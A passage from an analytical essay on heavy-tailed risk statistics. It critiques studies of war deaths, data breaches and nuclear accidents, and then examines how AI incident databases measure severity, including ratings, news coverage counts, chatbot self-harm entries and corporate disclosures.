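L is the smallest death toll under study and H is the largest possible, which Cirillo and Taleb set at the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The conversion barely changes the death toll of any war on record. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War become 73.4 million. It increases tolls near the limit much more. A war that killed half of humanity, 3.6 billion people, would get a value of 5 billion, one that killed 90% would get 16.6 billion, and one that killed everybody would get infinity. Because the converted values have no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit an ordinary power-law tail to them and then convert the fitted curve back into deaths. The resulting distribution stops at 7.2 billion and has a finite mean.

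They call this the shadow mean because it includes possible wars larger than any that have happened. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with each toll scaled up to the world population of 2015, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded conflicts' plain average of 17.7 million. The gap depends on the threshold and on the scaling. With scaled deaths, the shadow mean is nearly three times the plain average at the lowest threshold and less than twice the plain average at the highest. Without scaling, it is between 1.6 and 7.5 times the plain average. In a later book, Taleb reports ratios of 3.3 to 3.8 and concludes that the record understates the true mean by a factor of at least three.

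The direction of this correction is more believable than its size. Sample averages from a heavy-tailed distribution are usually too low, but the shadow mean also depends on the assumption that the same power law continues from the wars on record up to the death of everyone on Earth. Cirillo and Taleb show that raising the maximum death toll from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the mean only to 40.4 million, but with their exponent, a maximum ten times lower would cut the mean by more than half. The data are not enough to determine the real maximum, because no conflict on the list killed more than 19% of the people then alive.

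Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the exponent, however, is robust. Death tolls for ancient wars are often rough guesses, and those for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million. When Cirillo and Taleb replaced each toll with a random value between its lowest and highest estimates, they got nearly the same exponent. When they resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, the fitted mean was finite in fewer than 0.5% of the samples. This is strong evidence that a few wars account for most of the deaths. Shuffling the dates of all 565 conflicts would leave the exponent unchanged, so it can't show whether there is a trend.

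To assess the trend, Cirillo and Taleb looked at the gaps between large wars. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If the chance of a new war does not depend on the time since the last one, as in Richardson's model, about half of these gaps should last 60 years or more, so six decades without such a war would not be surprising.

Over the full two thousand years, the gaps differ from their mean by 114 years on average, which is more than the roughly 68 years a memoryless process would produce. Missing records from antiquity could explain this. Cirillo and Taleb ran their formal test only on the 504 conflicts since 1500, and they could not reject a constant rate. But a chart in their less technical paper shows the number of conflicts per twenty years clearly rising since 1500, which they say may reflect better record-keeping. If record-keeping improved enough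 to produce that rise, it could also hide a real fall, as a rising reporting probability can in an AI incident database.

### The case that something changed

The economist Michael Spagat, in a talk about Cirillo and Taleb's work, called it a truism that if the future resembles the past, it will include some enormous wars. The dispute is about whether the future will still resemble the past. Anyone who fits one model to all of history assumes that it will, so the model's forecasts of terrible wars are not evidence against a recent change.

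The debate moved to *Significance*, a magazine for statisticians, where Cirillo and Taleb's *What are the chances of war?* (2016) responded to a column, and Spagat and Pinker replied to them. Fagan and colleagues summarise the reply as saying that nobody can conclude that violence hasn't changed since the Second World War without directly comparing the periods before and after it. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel later made that comparison, splitting the record at 1945 or 1950. They rejected the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war but not for others. The dispute is also partly about what Pinker claimed. Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* describes him as optimistic that the trends will continue but cautious about prediction. A past decline could be real even if nobody could be sure it would last.

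The most direct challenge to Clauset uses the same 95 wars. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, describe an analysis that they carried out with Håvard Nygård. It models the whole range of war sizes, including those below Clauset's threshold. The chance that a war kills at most z soldiers is

**P(size ≤ z) = [u / (1 + u)]^a, where u = ((z − 1000) / μ)^θ**

Here μ (mu) sets the scale, θ (theta) is the tail exponent, and a shapes the lower end of the distribution. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård first rejected the hypothesis that these three numbers stayed the same throughout. They then allowed all three to change at an unknown date and tested how well each possible date fitted. The best fit was 1950, the year the Korean War began. Later wars had a lower median death toll and a less heavy tail. The date is very uncertain, and 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates.

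Cunen and Hjort tried to narrow down the date of the change with a second source, the frequency of the word "anti-war" in millions of digitised books. If a change in attitudes made wars smaller, the word should have become more common at about the same time. The books alone gave an estimate of 1962, and the two sources together gave 1965. Cunen and Hjort acknowledge that this method is weak. It assumes that vocabulary and battle deaths changed at the same time, which is close to what people on both sides of the debate want to find out. They also warn that adding a poor source to a good one can make the result noisier.

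Fagan and colleagues applied their version of PELT, which allows any number of changes, and trusted a change most when both of their penalty settings found it. In the Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars, they found one change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Kristian Gleditsch's list of wars gave broadly similar results, with further possible changes around 1840 and in the mid-1930s. As a check, they applied the method to wars in which no state took part and found no change.

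The dates of the changes are approximate. Fagan and colleagues chose their method using simulations, in which the best version placed only 32% of the changes it reported within eight wars (roughly three years) of the true change.

They found a violent period from about 1910 to 1950. This supports the long peace when later wars are compared with the world wars. It offers less support for Pinker's claim of a decline over centuries, because wars after 1950 could be smaller than those of 1910 to 1950 but no smaller than those of the nineteenth century.

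### How the same wars give different answers

The period chosen for comparison matters a great deal. The likelihood-ratio statistic from the previous section can compare the five large wars of 1940 to 2003 with Clauset's counts for earlier years:

| Earlier period | Large wars | Average interval | LR against 1940–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years | 0.2 |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 8.7 |
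| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years | 2.4 |

A value above 3.84 would be significant for periods fixed in advance. The postwar decades are far more peaceful than the age of the world wars but differ little from the nineteenth century. The middle row is not a fair test because historians single out 1914 to 1939 for being so violent, and as Cirillo and Taleb point out, a drop is natural after any spike. A regulator who measured AI safety from the worst year on record would have the same problem.

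The studies also measure different things. Clauset counted large wars per unit of time. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård looked at the size of each war, as did Fagan and colleagues, who used dates only to put the wars in order. These measures can disagree when wars become more or less frequent. Before 1946 a war between states began about every 2.2 years, and afterwards about every 1.5 years. At most five of the 38 wars since 1946 (13%) were large, compared with at least 19 of the 57 before (33%). The likelihood-ratio statistic for that difference in shares is 5.2, which is significant if 1945 was fixed in advance, but well below the stricter threshold that applies if the year was chosen by searching through every possible one.

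The typical war seems to have become smaller, while wars became somewhat more common, and the two changes partly cancelled out in the number of large wars. Whether war has declined therefore depends on whether we measure the share of wars that become large, which indicates how likely a new war is to turn into a catastrophe, or the number of large wars per year, which indicates how many catastrophes to expect this century.

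The choice of threshold has a similar effect. Clauset fits his power law to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and defines a large war as one with at least 26,625, so a change among smaller wars has little effect on his results. The change-point studies use every war above 1,000 deaths, so a change they report could be mostly among wars with a few thousand deaths. They have more data, but a smaller share of it concerns the huge wars that cause most of the deaths.

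Adding civil wars makes the sample several times larger but also changes the mix of wars in it. Clauset and colleagues' study of escalation found that the fighting within a war can grow or shrink tenfold from one year to the next, and that the two are about equally likely. A few years of growth can turn a small war into a vast one. Their simulations reproduced the sizes of real wars only when they included these jumps. But civil wars, unlike wars between states, tend to calm down once they become very large. In a list that includes both, war sizes can therefore appear to change when only the proportion of each type has changed.

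The number of events depends partly on how researchers divide them. Pinker treated the Mongol invasions, which lasted more than a century, as a single event. Cirillo and Taleb say that other historians divide them into 12 to 55 conflicts. Combining old wars while splitting recent ones makes the past look more severe, so Cirillo and Taleb split any event longer than 25 years, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary.

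### Dividing deaths by world population

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to measure a war by its total deaths or by the share of the world's population it killed. The An Lushan rebellion killed perhaps 13 million people when the world held about 240 million, which is equivalent to about 390 million deaths in the population of 2015. On the same scale, the 73 million deaths of the Second World War become about 230 million. The Second World War killed more than five times as many people as the An Lushan rebellion, but a much smaller share of the world's population.

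Whether large wars appear to have become rarer can depend on whether size is measured in raw deaths or in deaths relative to world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) estimates the probability that the share of wars above a given size fell after a given year. It uses 570 wars from Gleditsch's list, including civil wars, from 1816 to 2007. For raw deaths, this probability, averaged over all sizes, never exceeds 0.37. For deaths relative to world population, it passes 0.66, van Weezel's threshold for calling a decline likely, in 1940 and peaks in 1947. After 1947, the share of wars above most sizes is only about half of what would be expected from the earlier wars.

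The 0.37 figure is probably too low. Its average includes the share of wars with at least 1,000 deaths, which can't fall because every war on the list is that large. The method also compares the earlier wars with all the wars, earlier and later combined, which makes any difference look smaller. The contrast between raw and scaled deaths remains, because both calculations share these flaws.

Pinker divides war deaths by world population to show the risk to an individual. A war that kills a million people is less likely to kill any given person in a world of 7 billion than in a world of 1 billion. Dividing by population is correct if what matters is a person's chance of dying violently, and on this measure the evidence for a decline is fairly good.

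Clauset objects that scaling war deaths by world population assumes every person on Earth adds equally to the violence of every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. There is little evidence that war deaths grow in proportion to population. If they don't, dividing by a population that has grown several times over since 1823 creates an apparent decline even when wars are unchanged. Counting wars per pair of countries has a similar effect. If the number of countries rose from 50 to 200, the number of pairs would rise from 1,225 to 19,900, so a constant number of wars would look like a 94% decline.

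Cirillo and Taleb side with the psychologist Robert Epstein, who doubts that anyone should be satisfied with a decrease in violence that is only relative to population. Epstein wrote that, by this relative standard, Pinker would be content with two million war deaths a year in a world of nine billion people. But Cirillo and Taleb also concede that when the population is growing, a constant rate of violence gives the illusion of rising casualties.

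Both measures are legitimate. Relative deaths measure how dangerous war is for the average person, while raw deaths better indicate whether the process that produces wars has changed and how bad the next war could be. It is a mistake to present a decline in relative deaths as a decline in raw deaths. Adjusting for exposure makes more sense for AI incidents than for wars, since each mile a self-driving car covers is another opportunity for a crash. But dividing the deaths in a single crash by all the miles driven that year would not show whether crashes had become less severe.

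### What "no significant change" leaves open

Failing to reject a stationary model is weak evidence that the model is true. The evidence is weaker when the test has less statistical power, which is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size.

The count of large wars gives a poor chance of detecting a real change. If the rate had halved after 1939, from one large war every 6.2 years to one every 12.3, a test comparing 1823–1939 with 1940–2003 would detect the change only about three times in ten. There were 19 large wars in the first period, so the difference would be statistically significant only if the second had three or fewer, which means a fall of about 70% in the rate. The second period had five, which is about what we would expect if the rate had halved but is also compatible with no change.

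Clauset is careful to say that the analysis rules out only a dramatic change, not a smaller one. Postwar efforts to prevent large wars haven't yet altered the statistics enough to show whether they are working. Cirillo and Taleb are less consistent. In one passage they write that the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change, which their tests support. In another they say that humanity is as violent as ever, but this doesn't follow from those tests.

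Their argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Under a heavy tail, one enormous war can show that a supposedly peaceful era was not safe, while decades without one show very little. They simulated the whole history of war to see what trends chance would produce, and found that the fall since 1945 was only 0.37 standard deviations from no trend. That makes the fall very weak evidence of safety. But those who doubt that the world is safer have no proof of constant danger either, so which side appears to be right often depends on which side has to prove its case.

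A steady total can also hide real changes that offset each other. Clauset suggests that peace among the European powers may be genuine, with well-understood causes, while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If these trends cancel out, a test on the global total can't distinguish them from Richardson's model, however many years of data it has. That would require separate records for each region, which would each contain even fewer large wars.

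## Evidence from data breaches and nuclear accidents

Data breaches and nuclear accidents are easier to study than wars. Thousands of breaches have been recorded, and the number of personal records exposed is an obvious measure of each one's size. Nuclear accidents are fewer, but researchers can estimate the cost of each and count the reactors running at the time.

### Two studies of data breaches

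*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that breach sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean. Two later studies examined whether breaches were getting worse. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) used a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. For *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) merged the two largest databases they could find.

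| | Edwards and colleagues | Wheatley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | United States, 2005 to September 2015 | All countries, 2007 to April 2015 |
| Breaches analysed | 2,253 of all sizes | 619 above 50,000 records |
| Fitted distribution | Lognormal, with extra skew for accidental breaches | Power law with an upper limit |
| Trend in frequency | None | None overall, some growth outside the US |
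| Trend in size | None | Tail exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 |

Edwards and colleagues also simulated breaches from a model with no trend to measure how much the yearly totals vary by chance. The security company Symantec had reported that the number of exposed records rose by 493% from 2012 to 2013. Part of that rise came from one breach first listed at 200 million records and later corrected to 3.1 million. The corrected rise was still 282%, but a rise that large occurred in 17.6% of the simulated year-to-year comparisons.

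Wheatley and colleagues agreed that large breaches were not becoming more frequent, but found that they were getting bigger. By 2015, a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million, roughly double what the 2007 exponent implies.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice between a lognormal and a power law makes little difference in the tail, where the two curves are nearly indistinguishable. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) compared them on 101 hacking breaches of more than 100,000 records and found log-likelihoods of −204 for a power law with an upper limit and −205 for the lognormal. Edwards and colleagues fitted one lognormal to breaches of every size, including the many accidental ones that expose a few hundred records, and it fits less well above a million records.

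The disagreement about the trend is more serious. Edwards and colleagues allowed the size of the typical breach to change over time but kept the spread of sizes fixed, so they could easily have missed a tail that became heavier while the typical breach stayed the same. They also checked breaches of at least 500,000 records separately and found no trend there either, but only 93 of those were malicious. If the tail exponent had been falling as fast as Wheatley and colleagues estimated, a test on 93 breaches would have detected the fall at most about a third of the time.

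Combining different kinds of breach can also hide a trend. The 2019 study by Wheatley and colleagues covers 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records, up to September 2017. The overall rate of breaches above 50,000 records was still constant. But hacks of more than 10,000 records became 8% more common each year, and hacks of more than a million records became 19% more common each year. The tail exponent for hacks fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. Lost laptops, accidental disclosures and thefts by insiders showed no clear trend in size. Edwards and colleagues had grouped hacks with insider theft and card fraud, and those two made up 40% of the category.

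The growth in hacks doesn't prove that security got worse. The 2019 study did not adjust for exposure, and companies were storing far more personal data by 2017 than in 2005, so the same quality of security could have led to larger breaches.

Reporting delays can create the opposite illusion. The last two years of the 2019 data had about 20% fewer breaches than average. Wheatley and colleagues attribute this to breaches that had not yet reached the database. In an earlier sample, half the breaches took more than 49 days to enter the database and a tenth took more than 570 days.

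### A breach larger than either model expected

The largest breach in the 2019 data exposed 3 billion records. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues had estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records, and that this limit would grow by half over five years. The estimate seemed well supported because the largest breaches clustered just below the limit, producing the bend in the data that normally indicates a maximum. However, they warned that the limit might not hold, since Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users.

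The lognormal model did little better. Edwards and colleagues used it to estimate a 16% chance of a breach of at least 130 million records within three years. Extending their curve to 3 billion records gives a chance well below 1%, but a breach of that size became public within those three years. Both models described the existing data well but failed to predict the most important breach.

### From records to money

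A heavy tail in the number of records breached doesn't necessarily mean an equally heavy tail in cost. The 2019 study reviews two estimates of how cost grows with the number of records. In one, based on breaches of up to 100,000 records, cost rises with the number of records to the power 0.76. In the other, which includes larger breaches, the power is 0.3. If the tail exponent for records is ζ and cost grows as the number of records to the power b, the tail exponent for cost is ζ/b. With ζ = 0.35, the first estimate gives a tail exponent of 0.46 for cost and the second gives 1.17, so the mean cost is infinite in the first case and finite in the second. This matters to insurers because full cover can be impossible when the expected loss is infinite, as *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) points out.

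Many breaches have no recorded size. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) counts 13,808 of them in the Clearinghouse's list over 13 years, rising from about 300 a year in 2008–2011 to 1,109 in 2017. It fills in the missing sizes by assuming that these breaches together exposed the same number of records every year. That may be reasonable for estimating overall cost, but it means the completed data can't be used to look for a trend in the number of records these breaches exposed.

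The newest study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), looks at cyber incidents that hit many organisations at once, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. The researchers started from a list of 24 such catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $800 million. Only six were in the last decade, too few to fit a distribution, so they used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events with more than one victim. They found over 150. They measured size by the number of victims because insurance payouts are capped and some claims were still open, and they gave more weight to years with fewer claims.

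A power law was plausible for these events. Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.70 to 0.85. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020–2024 should occur about once every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

The number of victims is a reasonable stand-in for cost, because the four events already on the list of catastrophes all ranked among the ten with the most victims. But the forecast extrapolates from five years of data to two centuries and assumes that the power law holds for events 100 times larger than any in the data. The 3-billion-record breach shows how wrong such an assumption can be.

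### Nuclear accidents became rarer

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) collects 216 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2014 and measures each by its total cost in 2013 dollars. This cost includes destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death, according to an earlier version of the work, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015). The 2016 paper's main analysis uses the 104 events that cost at least $20 million, because records of smaller events are less complete.

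They divided the number of events each year by the number of reactors in operation to get a rate. This rate fell substantially from the 1960s, dropped again after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and then levelled off at about 0.003 events per reactor per year. With 388 reactors running, that is slightly more than one event a year.

This is fairly good evidence of improvement. Wheatley and colleagues think the industry probably began to report more events after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. More reporting would raise the recorded rate, so the true rate may have fallen even more than the recorded rate.

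Accident sizes also changed. In the 2015 version, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6. The difference between the two periods has a p-value of 0.015, which somewhat overstates the evidence because Wheatley and colleagues looked for a change around 1980 after seeing one in a chart. Better reporting of small accidents could also explain part of the fall in the median.

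The tail after 1980 would still be heavy without Chernobyl and the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Removing both from the 59 events would raise an exponent of 0.55 to only about 0.63, which still implies an infinite mean. But these two accidents account for 84% of the total cost of the full set of 216 events, and the ten costliest events account for about 94%.

Expected future losses therefore depend mostly on how much the worst possible accident would cost. The 2015 version estimates an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much. The accident rate would have to fall by nearly three-quarters to offset that difference. A regulator could know that accidents had become much rarer and still not know whether the expected loss was acceptable.

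### Dragon kings

Wheatley and colleagues argue that the worst nuclear accidents, which they call "dragon kings", are too large even for the fitted power law. In their account, once an accident passes a certain point, failures set off further failures and operators lose control, so the accident becomes far larger than the pattern of smaller ones suggests.

The best evidence that the largest nuclear accidents form a separate group comes from radiation releases. Each additional point on the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale means ten times as much radiation released. Fifteen events score above 3.5. Eleven of them are no higher than about 5, and the other four (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident of 1957) are all between 7 and 8. A power law would not normally leave such a gap. A model with a separate group for the largest events fits significantly better than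 a single power law (p = 0.04).

Only four events score above 7. The power law fitted to the smaller releases predicts about one of the fifteen, but its exponent is so uncertain that lowering it by one standard error raises the prediction to between three and four. The gap between 5 and 7 is therefore more convincing evidence than the number of events above it.

The evidence from costs is weaker. Tests on the three costliest accidents gave p-values of roughly 0.09 to 0.11, and the 2015 version reports that the largest costs still seem to follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes from the radiation and cost data together that the largest accidents are dragon kings, but says that its tests lose power on the top 20 events. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, which uses a much larger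 database of accident precursors, also finds a power law with a separate group of runaway events.

If dragon kings are real, analysts who extrapolate from small accidents will underestimate the largest ones, however carefully they fit the curve. But if a separate process turns ordinary accidents into disasters, engineers may be able to find and interrupt it.

### Objections to the nuclear data

The 2015 version discusses several objections from nuclear specialists. Some say that every reactor is different, so an industry-wide rate is a poor guide to any particular plant. This is a good reason not to apply the average to a new design, and Wheatley and colleagues accept that most of their data come from older reactors. But the average can still describe the existing fleet.

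Another objection is that the industry learns from each accident, so the past is a poor guide to the future. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants introduced full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers successfully use past losses to price risks even though their customers also learn. The researchers also allow the rate and severity of accidents to change over time. This answers much of the objection, but not for the reforms after Fukushima, because the data end less than four years after that accident.

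The exposure measure is also imperfect, because the rate divides all 216 events by the number of reactors even though some were accidents at uranium mills, fuel plants and waste sites. If those sites became safer or closed, the rate would fall even if reactors were as dangerous as before. A separate rate for accidents at reactors would show whether this matters.

### What made these tests possible

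Datasets of breaches and nuclear accidents record the size of many events, while AI incident databases mostly do not. By January 2015, 48 of the 50 American states required organisations to disclose data breaches, so researchers depended less on what journalists chose to cover. For nuclear accidents, Wheatley and colleagues had to estimate many of the costs themselves from archives, regulatory reports and company filings. Researchers could do the same for well-documented AI incidents without waiting for a new law.

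Nuclear power also has a simple, public measure of exposure: the number of operating reactors. The breach studies have no equivalent count of the personal data that organisations hold. The nuclear data also cover six decades, long enough to compare many years before and after a major reform.

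## How severe recorded AI incidents are

No published study appears to have fitted a power law to the harm done by AI incidents. AI incident databases rarely record harm in deaths or dollars, so researchers have instead used rating scales, numbers of news reports, and a language model's estimates of how many people an entry covers. None of these measures yet supports fitting the tail of the harm distribution.

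### Ratings from 1 to 5

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has the most complete severity data. It uses a language model to score the AIID's incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT based the scale on a taxonomy of harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and added measurable criteria to make the scores more objective. In its description of the scale, MIT doesn't report how often the scores agree with human judgement.

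The tracker gives each incident 30 scores. It covers ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, and for each type it scores direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the June 2026 version, which has 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents score 1 and ten score 5.

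Severity scores can't be used to estimate a tail exponent, even if they look heavy-tailed, because they rank events without measuring how many times larger one is than another. For example, an aircraft incident from 2018 scores 4 for direct physical harm, while a warehouse incident from the same year scores 2. The scores show that the aircraft incident was worse, but not whether it was twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

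The scores for financial harm show how much this matters. Suppose that no incident scored 0, so that 332 scored 2 or more. The ten that scored 5 are 3% of those. If losses follow a power law, the tail exponent is the logarithm of 332/10 divided by the logarithm of another ratio, between the smallest loss that earns a 5 and the smallest that earns a 2. The result depends on what we assume about the steps of the scale:

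| Each step multiplies the loss by | Smallest 5 compared with smallest 2 | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 1.68 |
| 3 | 27 times | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 0.51 |

The same scores imply a finite mean loss in the first two rows and an infinite one in the third. Giving each score a fixed dollar range would remove this ambiguity, because an analyst could then fit a power law to the number of incidents in each range. But the language model would have to choose the right range for each incident, often from news stories that don't say how much was lost. The scores also wouldn't show how large the losses in the top range were.

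### What the order alone can show

Ordered scores can still show whether one group of incidents tends to be more severe than another. Giudici and colleagues first calculate such a measure, called AIH, from the share of incidents at or below each score. A higher AIH means more incidents have high scores. For direct harm, malicious content has the highest AIH, at 0.36, and environmental harm has the lowest, at 0.25.

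Their main method is the Lorenz zonoid. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally people share a total such as national income, and the Gini index summarises that inequality in one number. A zonoid extends the curve to several quantities, in this case direct, indirect and inferred harm. A Lorenz curve of the amount of harm in each incident would show whether a few incidents account for most of the harm. The researchers have only scores, so they measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five scores. Their index is high when most incidents have the same score, whatever that score is.

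Environmental harm ranks first, with an index of 0.461, because nearly all the incidents did negligible environmental damage. MIT reports that only one incident has a score above 1 for direct environmental damage. If every incident had the same score for direct, indirect and inferred harm, the formula would give 0.462, whether that score was 1 or 5. The index ranks the ten types of harm in the reverse of their AIH order for direct harm, except for financial harm and differential treatment.

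Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, but they suggest that the highest-ranked types of harm may deserve closer examination when authorities set priorities. A regulator who followed this advice would start with a type of harm that has very few incidents in the database. AIH is the better guide, although it can't show how much worse one type of harm is than another.

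MIT also reports that incidents of toxic and malicious content have become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer rated negligible each year. The scores can support this comparison because it depends only on their order. But the trend covers only recorded incidents. A chatbot insulting somebody was news when chatbots were new. If journalists have since lost interest in such stories, the share of recorded incidents rated negligible would fall even if the real mix of harms stayed the same.

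### Self-driving incidents and the choice of weights

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% received one of the two lowest ratings.

A low rating doesn't mean an incident was mild. A Tesla on Autopilot was involved in a fatal crash in 2016, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but neither crash is rated substantial. The three incidents with that rating concern the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Abraham and colleagues explain that the ratings come from a field for national-security impact, which apparently reflects regulatory or social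 consequences more than physical injury.

To combine the ratings into a total, they gave a negligible incident a weight of 1, a minor one 3, a substantial one 10 and a severe one 50. Whether a few incidents dominate the total depends largely on the weights. With these weights, the three substantial incidents make up 17% of the total. No incident was rated severe. If negligible, minor and substantial incidents had weights of 1, 2 and 3, the substantial ones would make up 7.5%, and with weights of 1, 10 and 100, they would make up 41%.

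The weights also affect the trend. The monthly number of incidents was flat (p = 0.78), while the weighted total rose (p = 0.078). Abraham and colleagues think that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact even though their number is stable. The evidence for this is weak, because the p-value misses the usual threshold of 0.05 and two of the three heavily weighted incidents fall in the later half of the period, including the dispute over what Tesla told its customers.

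### A power law for news coverage

The closest thing to a published tail fit is for the number of news reports per incident. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses software to sort 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents, mostly in English and Chinese, into 54,386 clusters, each meant to represent one incident. About 30% of the clusters contain a single report, the average cluster has 4.87, and the largest has 151. The paper fits a power law to the cluster sizes and gets an exponent of about 2.53. If this is the density exponent, the tail exponent is 1.53, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance.

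This exponent measures how unevenly journalists cover AI incidents. Using it to estimate the distribution of harm would require evidence that coverage grows with harm at a known rate, and cases like the unreported credit-scoring model suggest that coverage doesn't.

The fit is doubtful even as a description of coverage. To save time, the software compared each report only with the 150 reports most similar in wording and the 150 most similar in extracted details, such as the company and the type of event. The largest cluster has 151 reports, which is one report plus 150 matches. The two lists can differ, so this isn't a strict limit on cluster size, but it may well have split the biggest stories into several clusters. About 1,900 clusters have more than 20 reports. If a tail exponent of 1.53 applied above 20 reports, the largest cluster would typically have a few thousand.

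The rule for grouping reports matters even more. In early trials, Zhang and colleagues grouped reports A, B and C together if the software matched A with B and B with C, even if it didn't match A with C. This produced one cluster of more than 260,000 reports, nearly as many as the whole final collection. They then switched to a stricter rule, which added a report to a cluster only if it matched every report already there. This rule can split one incident into several clusters, and in a test on 351 known incidents it produced 476.

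RiskNet also gives each incident one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act. These levels depend mainly on what a system is used for rather than how much damage it did, so they can't substitute for a measure of severity. The model that assigned them chose the correct level in only 54% of test cases.

### Two entries that decide a total

Counting the people harmed would avoid the problems of ratings and news coverage, but the count can depend on a single coding decision. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to classify each entry as matching or not, and to estimate the lowest and highest number of harms the entry covered. By default, the model's input was the entry's title, short description and the names of the parties involved,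 without the underlying news reports.

Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024, each with one harm. They found 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

Six of the 12 entries concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which researchers got dangerous answers from chatbots. The other three are composites, which describe a general pattern rather than a particular event. One composite covers a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Another covers an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The third covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seem designed to promote suicide and other harms. The OpenAI entry and the one on harmful characters account for nearly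 all of the total. If each of the other ten entries counted as one harm, these two would make up 99.9% of even the lower estimate.

| How the entries are counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| One harm per entry | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| One harm per entry, without composites | 2 | 9 | 4.5 times |
| Individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

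All four rows describe the same entries. Counting every estimated harm makes a handful of cases amount to a catastrophe. This count is also questionable because a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts may still have received a helpful answer.

Leaving out the composites has a drawback too, because most harmful conversations never reach a newspaper. Six is certainly far too low, and a company's figures for its whole user base may be closer to the true scale. But those figures don't belong in a list of incident sizes, because OpenAI's statement describes many separate conversations, which a tail fit would treat as one enormous event.

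Mengesha and colleagues tested their language model against human raters only on whether entries matched. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the chatbot search, the model's average agreement with the human raters was 0.81, and the humans' average agreement with each other was 0.68. This supports the list of matching entries, though the researchers call the test a sanity check because it used four raters and a single run of the model. They reported no agreement score for the estimated number of harms, which determines the total.

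Their written procedure also rules out any conclusion about a trend when either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. Their cleaned-up results from the OECD's monitor include one harm in 2024 and four in 2025. The counts rose in both databases, but they are too small to measure the increase.

### Missing money losses

Money is the obvious measure of harm from fraud, business failures and lawsuits, and listed companies must disclose losses that matter to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether AI incidents appear in these disclosures. They matched 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 12 months after each incident.

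Companies disclosed only four of the 307 incidents as specific events. For three more, they disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident. For another 278, they gave only general warnings about similar risks, and for the remaining 22 they disclosed nothing related. The few substantial disclosures include financial effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. These figures measure costs to the companies, not harm to anyone else.

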